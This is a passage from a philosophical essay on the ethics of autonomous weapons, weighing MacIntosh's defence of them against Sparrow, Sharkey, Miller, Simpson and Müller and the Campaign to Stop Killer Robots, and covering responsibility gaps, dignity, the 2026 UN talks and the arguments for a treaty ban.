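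Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, uses the idea of command responsibility to try to show that people are still responsible when machines kill. The main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the murder of an Iraqi family after telling a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His superiors were to blame for leaving him in a position to do it. Schieman also cites the Yamashita standard, named after a Japanese general executed after the Second World War, which holds commanders responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew. A commander who sends out a machine that cannot kill discriminately is responsible in the same way.

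This deals well with careless commanders. But Schieman also says that we might think Green's superiors negligent even if he had killed nobody, and that their blame is more or less independent of his. If so, they are to blame for negligence, and their blame does not obviously grow to include the killer's share when the killer is a machine. In Sparrow's hardest case, the commander had no warning and took every reasonable precaution. Schieman is prepared to hold commanders responsible even where Sparrow thinks it unfair, and says "so much the worse for fairness". Schieman therefore accepts half of Sparrow's conclusion but denies that it is a reason not to use the weapons.

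Holding officers responsible might be less unfair if they knew in advance what they would have to answer for. The philosopher Miller (2025) argues that institutions can close responsibility gaps by redesigning people's roles, because someone who takes on a role also takes on its duties. An officer who knows these duties when she accepts command of autonomous weapons has less cause to complain than one who first learns of them at a court martial, but she still does not control what the machine decides.

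MacIntosh's appeal to law is brief. The 2016 article cites Jens Ohlin for the view that existing law can treat the user of an autonomous weapon like the mastermind of a system that does harm, whether made up of people or instruments. It also cites General Charles Dunlap for related points. This may show that courts would have somebody to convict, but Sparrow asks whether the conviction would be fair. A mastermind ordinarily intends the crime, whereas the commander in Sparrow's example may have intended a lawful attack.

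### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

A note in the 2021 chapter suggests that MacIntosh would blame commanders who knowingly hand authority to someone likely to commit an atrocity, or to a highly unpredictable machine. But he would allow them to delegate to a soldier who might lose his mind, or to a machine with a possible design flaw, if they think disaster is very unlikely relative to the good they expect to do.

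The commander would then answer for the decision to launch. If that decision was sound, she would not be to blame for the bad result. On MacIntosh's view, therefore, there can be wrongful killings for which nobody is to blame, although someone can explain why the risk was worth taking.

One such death might be an accident of the kind Sparrow accepts. A long series of them is harder to describe that way. Suppose that each launch has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in a massacre, and that each commander is right to accept that chance. If the launches are independent, the chance of at least one massacre in 1,000 launches is

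$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

No individual commander has done wrong, but the people who equipped the army with these weapons could see that a massacre was more likely than not. It makes sense to ask them, and not only the last officer to press a button, to justify the risk.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, develop this idea. They first turn the comparison with child soldiers around. When the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa arms children, its leader Joseph Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings, because it is negligent to give a weapon to any person or machine not competent to use it. This argument works when the deployer should have expected trouble, but less well if the machine has behaved better than human soldiers in years of testing and then bombs people who are surrendering, since using it was not obviously negligent.

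For ordinary malfunctions, Simpson and Müller compare weapons with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain conditions, an inspector checks it, and drivers are supposed to obey the weight limit. If it falls because the concrete was bad or a truck was too heavy, somebody is to blame. If it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed to protect it could do more good elsewhere. They think regulators should likewise decide how reliable a weapon must be. If the permitted rate were one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants, nobody would be to blame for deaths within that rate, though somebody might still owe compensation.

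MacIntosh would decide what rate is permissible by comparing expected benefits and harms. Simpson and Müller refuse to justify a risk to one person simply by adding up benefits to others. They illustrate the difference with policies for protecting 20 million people, some borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
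| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | Zero for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Simpson and Müller object to policy F because, although it saves more lives than E, it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. They accept G, which makes everyone safer, even though H would be fairer if it were available. They think autonomous weapons can be like G, because the soldiers they replace face no risk and civilians on the other side face less than they would from human troops. Their slogan is therefore "Regulate; don't ban", and they would permit a weapon only if it poses less risk to those civilians than an all-human force would, and as little as technology allows.

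If moral value is only the number of lives saved, MacIntosh's formula ranks F above E. He could avoid this by counting unfairness as a harm in itself, but Simpson and Müller protect the people at risk more firmly. Their argument also answers much of Sparrow's worry about respect, since an army could justify the weapon to the people it endangers. But they assume that human soldiers would otherwise fight the same war. Civilians are no safer if the weapons cause a war that nobody would otherwise have fought.

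### The firing squad

MacIntosh describes a case in which spreading responsibility is itself a benefit. Members of a firing squad don't know who fired the fatal shot, which spares their consciences. MacIntosh imagines several operators who each launch an autonomous drone at the same target. If they could follow and recall their drones, they might work out whose was most likely to kill. That operator might recall his drone, and the others might do the same in turn, until nobody was left to do the job or one person did it and bore the guilt alone. MacIntosh thinks it may be better if the operators can't find out whose drone is most likely to kill.

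MacIntosh calls this a "diffusion of responsibility", but the operators lose only the knowledge of who killed the target. Each of them launched a weapon intending to kill that person, and an officer presumably ordered it. On Miller's account of joint responsibility, people who act together for a shared end are each responsible for the outcome, jointly with the others. Sparrow could accept this too, because he objects to killings for which nobody can be held responsible, and here several people can be.

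This ignorance could hinder an investigation if a drone hit a bystander, because investigators would need to know who operated it and whether that person had been careless. The army could protect the operators' consciences by keeping a record that investigators can read but operators cannot.

### Deputies and free agents

A more serious difficulty arises in the 2021 chapter, where MacIntosh recommends leaving hard decisions to a "morally discerning but morally conscienceless machine". He says that if the machine also decided whether anyone had to die, it would be "in effect a morally autonomous agent".

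This machine seems to fall exactly into Sparrow's gap. It is discerning enough for its choices to count as its own, but it has no conscience and presumably cannot suffer punishment. The lack of a conscience, which makes it attractive to MacIntosh, also prevents it from being accountable. He can reply that the commander remains accountable, but then the machine spares her less than he hopes. She avoids the distress of choosing each victim, but she still has to answer for choices she did not make, which a conscientious person might find hard to live with.

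In his 2016 article, MacIntosh argues that a device should be "released into the wild", meaning allowed to choose its own behaviour, if and only if it can do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the contexts where it will operate. He adds that the device would have to be a full moral agent, and that full moral agents must care. Read strictly, this rules out machines without a conscience. It also rules out simpler weapons that the 2021 chapter allows, such as an aircraft carrier's automatic defences, because they do not act for moral reasons.

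Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser use a very similar premise against autonomous weapons, arguing that the weapons are objectionable partly because they cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, rejects both their argument and Sparrow's, and denies that the weapons are morally problematic in principle. MacIntosh cannot dismiss the premise so easily, since his 2016 article seems to accept it.

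MacIntosh evidently did not think that the two texts conflicted. In a footnote to the 2016 article, MacIntosh says that some work, such as nursing the dying, requires feeling, but that a necessary killing might be better done without it, and cites an early version of the 2021 chapter. The best way to reconcile the texts is to distinguish a limited deputy from a free agent. A free agent sets its own ends, and only a full moral agent should have that freedom. A deputy pursues ends that others set, in a role that others define, and needs only enough competence for that role. The 2014 draft supports this reading, since MacIntosh says there that a machine without interests cannot help decide what everyone's goals and laws should be, but can still play an instrumental role elsewhere in the system.

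Schieman compares a deputy whose abilities are uncertain to a teenager. The law gives teenagers more freedom than children and less than adults, partly because they can seem more mature than they are. Schieman suggests that commanders should be similarly cautious and give a machine narrower permissions than its skills might seem to justify. The US Navy's Aegis system can defend ships entirely by itself, but the navy generally reserves that mode for last-ditch defence against close threats.

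This reconciliation works for the carrier's defences but not for the machine that decides whether anyone has to die, which is hardly a deputy in any ordinary sense. MacIntosh would have to give up that machine until machines can care, and by then it would no longer be conscienceless. He would also be closer to Sparrow, who already accepts weapons that pursue targets but don't choose them. They would still disagree about a weapon that learns from experience and chooses whom to kill within a limited mission. Sparrow could say that the weapon's choices are no longer the commander's, and MacIntosh could reply that the mission is still the commander's.

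Closing the responsibility gap does not settle whether an autonomous weapon is permissible. Miller thinks that commanders, operators and designers can share responsibility for what these weapons do, but he would still prohibit any weapon that humans cannot override. He argues that machines cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence and can only follow substitutes, such as a rule to shoot at armed figures in a certain uniform who are not close to anyone else. He also finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override.

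MacIntosh's worry about hacking gives a reason. Miller's prohibition is also less strict than it sounds, because he allows that it could be right to use a weapon against a single fast attacker with civilians nearby, even though the operator, who could physically override it, would have no time to judge reliably. The commanders who chose to deploy it would be responsible for the result. If their decision to deploy it is enough to make them responsible in that case, it could also make them responsible for a weapon with no override. Miller would then need an objection to that weapon that doesn't rest on responsibility.

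## Dignity, ease of killing and spread: the case for a ban

Some of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if someone were always held responsible for what the weapons did. Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and five other organisations founded the Campaign in October 2012, and it now has more than 300 members, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page. It began by calling for a pre-emptive ban, a treaty that would stop states from developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. In the 2020 edition of Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit*, Mary Wareham wrote that this goal had not changed and that keeping meaningful human control was the positive way to frame it.

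By November 2021 the Campaign's guide for policy makers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), combined prohibitions with regulation. The treaty that Stop Killer Robots now wants would ban two kinds of weapon:

- weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, for example because nobody can limit where or for how long they operate, or because they can switch to a new type of target without human approval;
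- weapons that use sensors to target people, even under human control.

Other autonomous weapons would be legal if their users understood the weapon and its surroundings well enough to predict the effects. Dakota Digital Academy says the Campaign has fallen back to a rule about human control, but this leaves out the ban on targeting people, which would apply however much control users had. Under such a treaty, MacIntosh's aircraft carrier could probably keep its automatic defences, which detect fast objects in the sky, but an army could not use his machine that uses metal detectors to find armed people.

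### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to start negotiating an agreement by the end of 2026, and support looked broad. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject, as the Campaign announced in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Halfway through the Convention's review conference in November, 98 states wanted binding rules, by the Campaign's count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

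The UN conference ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft at about two that morning still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal force open. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text, and Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, adds Israel to the opponents of a binding treaty. The states have given themselves until 2028 to complete the work, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*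 (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

The Campaign has long considered a treaty outside the convention. Willing states wrote such treaties on landmines and cluster munitions after the same convention failed to deal with them. They could do so again, but the treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

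### Death by robot

The Campaign's argument from dignity concerns what it calls "digital dehumanisation". *Problems with autonomous weapons* explains that a weapon's sensors reduce a person to data, and that a machine that matches data to a pattern cannot recognise people as people. In the *Campaigner's Kit*, Bonnie Docherty and Matthew Griechen of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic connect this to the Martens clause in the law of war, which protects people whom no specific treaty covers by appeal to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". They cite a December 2018 survey of 26 countries in which more than 60% of people opposed killer robots. The survey is evidence for Asaro's claim about public morality, but it asked about killer robots in general, so it does not show whether people would prefer MacIntosh's good robot to his bad human.

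MacIntosh doubts that death by robot is inherently worse than death at human hands, and argues that it could be right to inflict it even if it were. Pain, for example, is always bad in itself, but someone in a burning building should still grab the hot door knob to get out. He also argues that readers would surely switch on an automatic sentry if it were their only defence against ISIL, the jihadist group, as it was about to overrun their village.

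Most people probably would. But the example relies on the view of the villagers, whom the sentry saves, to judge an indignity that the attackers suffer. It also works only if people can weigh this indignity against other things, as they weigh pain every day. Someone who thinks that killing by robot is more like torture will not accept that a military advantage can outweigh it, and may doubt that anything can.

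In another case, a person facing capture can choose between a quick death from a suicide machine and a slow beheading by a jihadist. MacIntosh expects people to choose the machine, but wanting to avoid a slow beheading would be enough to explain that choice. A fair comparison would make the two deaths equally quick and painful. The machine also kills someone who wants it to, which weapons rarely do.

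One of MacIntosh's reasons would survive a fairer comparison. He argues that a victim whose human killer could show mercy but refuses dies knowing that someone judged them unworthy of it, while a machine is impersonal, like a natural disaster. He allows that a human killer is sometimes preferable, and that he might choose a gentle death from a loving spouse over an impersonal euthanasia machine. This seems right, but it makes the dignity of a death depend on who the human killer is, and most soldiers resemble neither the jihadist nor the spouse.

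MacIntosh also compares being harmed by a machine with being helped by one. Someone dying of thirst in a desert would drink water dropped by a supply drone without feeling insulted that a machine had picked them out, and MacIntosh asks why harm should be different. One answer is that people owe a justification for harm that they do not owe for help. A prisoner could accept an anonymous gift and still object to an anonymous judge. MacIntosh anticipates part of this objection, that people may want to talk their way out, and replies that a suitable machine might listen, refer the case to a human, or simply kill, as a human might. But a machine that refers cases to a human is close to what advocates of human control want.

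MacIntosh argues that other people's dignity matters too. The dignity of a killer's victims may require his death, and a robot may be the only way to reach him. Or perhaps a decent executioner should not have to degrade himself by killing someone who has lost any right to a dignified death through monstrous acts. Both cases concern the punishment of a guilty individual, but armies mostly kill soldiers, many of them conscripts, who have done nothing monstrous. The Campaign also describes dignity as inherent, which suggests that not even the guilty can lose it.

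In his 2016 paper *Robots and respect*, Sparrow is concerned with ordinary enemy soldiers. He grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, so further examples of good results would not change his mind. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war one must treat an enemy as a person, which requires some relationship between the killer and the person killed. A sniper who judges that a particular soldier is a legitimate target has such a relationship with him. If a robot makes the judgment, nobody has that relationship with the soldier, and the army fails to respect its enemy's humanity.

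Sparrow acknowledges that this argument is strongest only if the robot itself does the killing. If soldiers use the robot to kill, whether they show disrespect depends on convention, meaning what people take such a death to express. He thinks even this is enough to justify prohibiting the weapons. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, published in the same journal, argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, since the crew of a long-range missile may not know whom it will kill either.

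The reply works well for weapons that carry out a human decision at a distance, which is how MacIntosh usually describes fire-and-forget weapons. It works less well for the machine he would allow to decide whether anyone has to die, because it is natural to say that this robot does the killing. MacIntosh also comes close to conceding the argument from convention. He ends his discussion of dignity by suggesting that an army may have to respect its enemy's conception of a dignified death, even at some risk to itself, partly to win the peace but perhaps also as a matter of principle. If most of the world finds death by robot degrading, that principle would apply to most wars.

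### Making force easier

The Campaign fears that governments will fight more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. It argues that remotely piloted drones have already led states to use lethal force where they previously would not have. In the *Campaigner's Kit*, Noel Sharkey adds that governments could avoid the consultation they need before sending troops.

MacIntosh replies in the 2014 draft that using force is at present too hard. To stop people who are doing great harm, a government has to mobilise a whole country and overcome its citizens' reluctance to risk their own lives and those of people they love. So it intervenes in the oil-rich Middle East, where it has interests, and neglects its duty in Africa. Cheap weapons that endanger none of its soldiers would let it do that duty without expecting anything in return. MacIntosh adds that a country can compensate more easily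 for having the weapons than for lacking them, because education and law enforcement can restrain its use of them but cannot win a war.

Anyone who thinks outside powers should have stopped the Rwandan genocide will see the appeal of this argument. But the reluctance that MacIntosh wants to bypass prevents bad wars as well as good ones, and it can restrain a government convinced it is right. He blames careless killing on weak policy, or on the lack of a free press to show people the results, rather than on robots. Yet one of the objections he sets out to answer is that states could use autonomous weapons in relative secrecy, and the press cannot show the results of an attack it does not know about.

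MacIntosh also considers the worry that enemies who have no soldiers to shoot at will attack civilians instead. He thinks robots might protect civilians well enough, but if not, he would rather a country's own civilians bore the risk than its soldiers or innocent people abroad. His reason is that civilians are numerous and scattered, so each would face only a small danger. This position takes away much of the weapons' political appeal, which is that nobody at home gets hurt.

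### Who has the weapons

In a draft dated November 2014, MacIntosh expected that responsible owners would have autonomous weapons first and could use them to stop others from getting any. In his view, most states that had the weapons, or soon would, were Western or becoming more so. Only a vast industrial society can build the largest machines, and he argued that such a society can exist only if it is approximately just. He thought trade had begun to draw even China and Russia towards the West, although Russia had annexed Crimea eight months before the date of the draft.

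Recent evidence counts against MacIntosh on who uses the weapons. Russia launched the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports growing use of autonomous weapons, mainly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, and Mills adds Sudan. These brief reports do not distinguish drones that choose their own targets from drones steered by a pilot, so they are weak evidence of how far autonomy has spread. According to ABC News, activists themselves say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but have not been widely deployed.

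MacIntosh's reasoning was doubtful in any case, since the Soviet Union built nuclear missiles and space stations without being approximately just. He was reassured that small groups could not build drones "as big as passenger liners", but much smaller drones are dangerous enough, and he himself foresaw that such groups might acquire mini-drones able to fly a grenade into anyone's bedroom.

MacIntosh predicted that if the weapons became as common as guns, everyone would have to be nicer to everyone else. He said that Americans own hundreds of millions of guns and that the number of gun deaths each year is five orders of magnitude smaller. The difference is about four orders of magnitude, since roughly 33,000 Americans died from gunshots in 2014. Neither figure shows that guns make people nicer, because neither compares the United States with similar places that have fewer guns.

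He also expected the weapons to threaten dictators more than democracies, because a democracy can easily replace a leader who is killed. Sharkey fears the opposite, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and a dictator could replace them with machines that always fire when ordered.

### The debate with Sharkey

Sharkey and MacIntosh debated in Halifax on 21 March 2018. Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped found the Campaign, and wanted a total ban. According to University of King's College's *Noel Sharkey & Duncan MacIntosh square off* (2018), MacIntosh defended a fairly modest set of uses: patrolling a demilitarised zone, fighting in the air, and doing work that would expose soldiers to contamination or injury. He said armies should find out what a weapon's design enables it to do and send it only on missions that suit it.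 Situations involving surrendering combatants, child soldiers or civilians, he said, need "a vastly more intelligent machine". He also opposed using the weapons if they would not save lives.

This is much more cautious than the 2014 draft. It excludes most battles in or near towns, at least until machines improve. Even the demilitarised zone is a difficult case, because soldiers have defected across the one between the two Koreas, and a robot sentry there would have to recognise someone who was giving himself up.

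Sharkey replied that the artificial intelligence of the time could not follow the laws of war. Those laws require an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian to assume that he is, and Sharkey said an algorithm cannot do that. The claim is too strong as stated, because a programmer can easily program a machine not to fire below a certain level of confidence. But the machine can still misidentify someone with high confidence, especially in situations unlike those in its training data, and the rule would not stop it from firing.

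Sharkey's greatest worry was that robots would make war faster and more destructive. He expected other countries to produce cheap copies, and he did not believe that robots would fight in people's place: "When my robots beat your robots, you're still going to fight." MacIntosh advises choosing missions carefully, but this does little about Sharkey's worries, since buyers of cheap copies may not follow the advice.

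### Landmines

Critics often use landmines as a warning against weapons that nobody reconsiders. MacIntosh responds with the example of an army that is short of soldiers and can protect a remote power installation only with an automatic device. He argues that the mistake with landmines is laying them without a plan to deactivate them, even though anyone can foresee that the war will end. He doesn't object to a mine exploding without a human present to decide. He would accept mines that became harmless over time, or that the army had a plan to switch off and collect, especially where only an enemy would have reason to approach.

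Landmines do much of their harm after the fighting, but they can also kill the wrong person during a war, because a mine cannot distinguish a soldier's step from a child's. A deactivation date does not prevent those wartime deaths. MacIntosh relies on the location to keep civilians safe, and wants it to be virtually certain that only the enemy will come there. The longer a weapon waits, the harder it is to be that certain. He calls the difference between a weapon that strikes within seconds and one that strikes years later "merely one of degree", but in those years someone could build a farm or a road there. Sharkey imagines robots that recharge from solar panels and keep patrolling after a war has ended.

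The states that wrote the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty were stricter than MacIntosh. They banned all anti-personnel mines, including those that deactivate themselves, although a careful army could probably have used some of the self-deactivating ones without hurting any civilians.

### From permissible uses to a ban

Blinding lasers show even more clearly that a weapon with permissible uses may still deserve a ban. Most attackers would rather lose their sight than their lives, so blinding one can be kinder than killing him. States nevertheless banned the lasers pre-emptively in 1995. MacIntosh's cases involve an ideal deployer, but a law has to cover every army that might acquire the weapon.

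MacIntosh does not discuss a treaty ban in either the 2014 draft or the 2021 chapter. The chapter rejects Asaro's proposal that law should require human control, which implies opposition to a treaty based on that requirement. The draft goes further by encouraging the "general proliferation" of automated weapons, which no ban could allow. Human Rights Watch (2016), by contrast, compares a ban with other policies and concludes that only an absolute ban could effectively address all its concerns.

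The 2014 draft's proviso that the weapons must mostly belong to a just society also bears on the law. MacIntosh sees "no other way" for their use to be just. Whether the condition holds depends on who has the weapons, and his predictions about that were wrong. But the proviso does not commit him to a ban, because he could withdraw his defence of the weapons and still doubt that a treaty would keep them from the wrong people.

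MacIntosh's theory of rational choice supports a more direct argument for a ban, though he does not make it himself. A state could judge its use of autonomous weapons as it would judge a deterrent threat, by the strategy behind it. Suppose the state expects a better outcome if all states give up these weapons than if each uses them whenever its own calculations favour doing so. Joining a treaty is then the better strategy, and the state should keep to it even when breaking it would save lives. MacIntosh could hardly object that the treaty forbids some good acts, since his own theory sometimes requires an act that looks bad in isolation.

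The inference depends heavily on which states would obey a ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a treaty states would use the weapons rightly 60 times, saving 10 lives each time, and wrongly 40 times, losing 20 lives each time. The net loss is 200 lives. A treaty that every state obeyed would reduce the loss to zero. But responsible states are more likely to obey, so suppose the treaty prevents 90% of the right uses and only 30% of the wrong ones. The net loss rises to 500 lives. If the treaty still prevented 90% of the right uses, it would have to prevent more than 67.5% of the wrong ones to do better than no treaty.

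Gauthier's theory has a similar limit, because his rational agents keep agreements only with those they expect to do the same. Russia would not even accept the word "negotiate" in November, which gives other states reason to doubt that it would keep an agreement. The Campaign replies that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions have reduced suffering even though not all the major military powers signed them. Treaties can do this by making a weapon disreputable and making it hard for its manufacturers to get financing. That pressure would probably work less well on drones that anyone can build from commercial parts.
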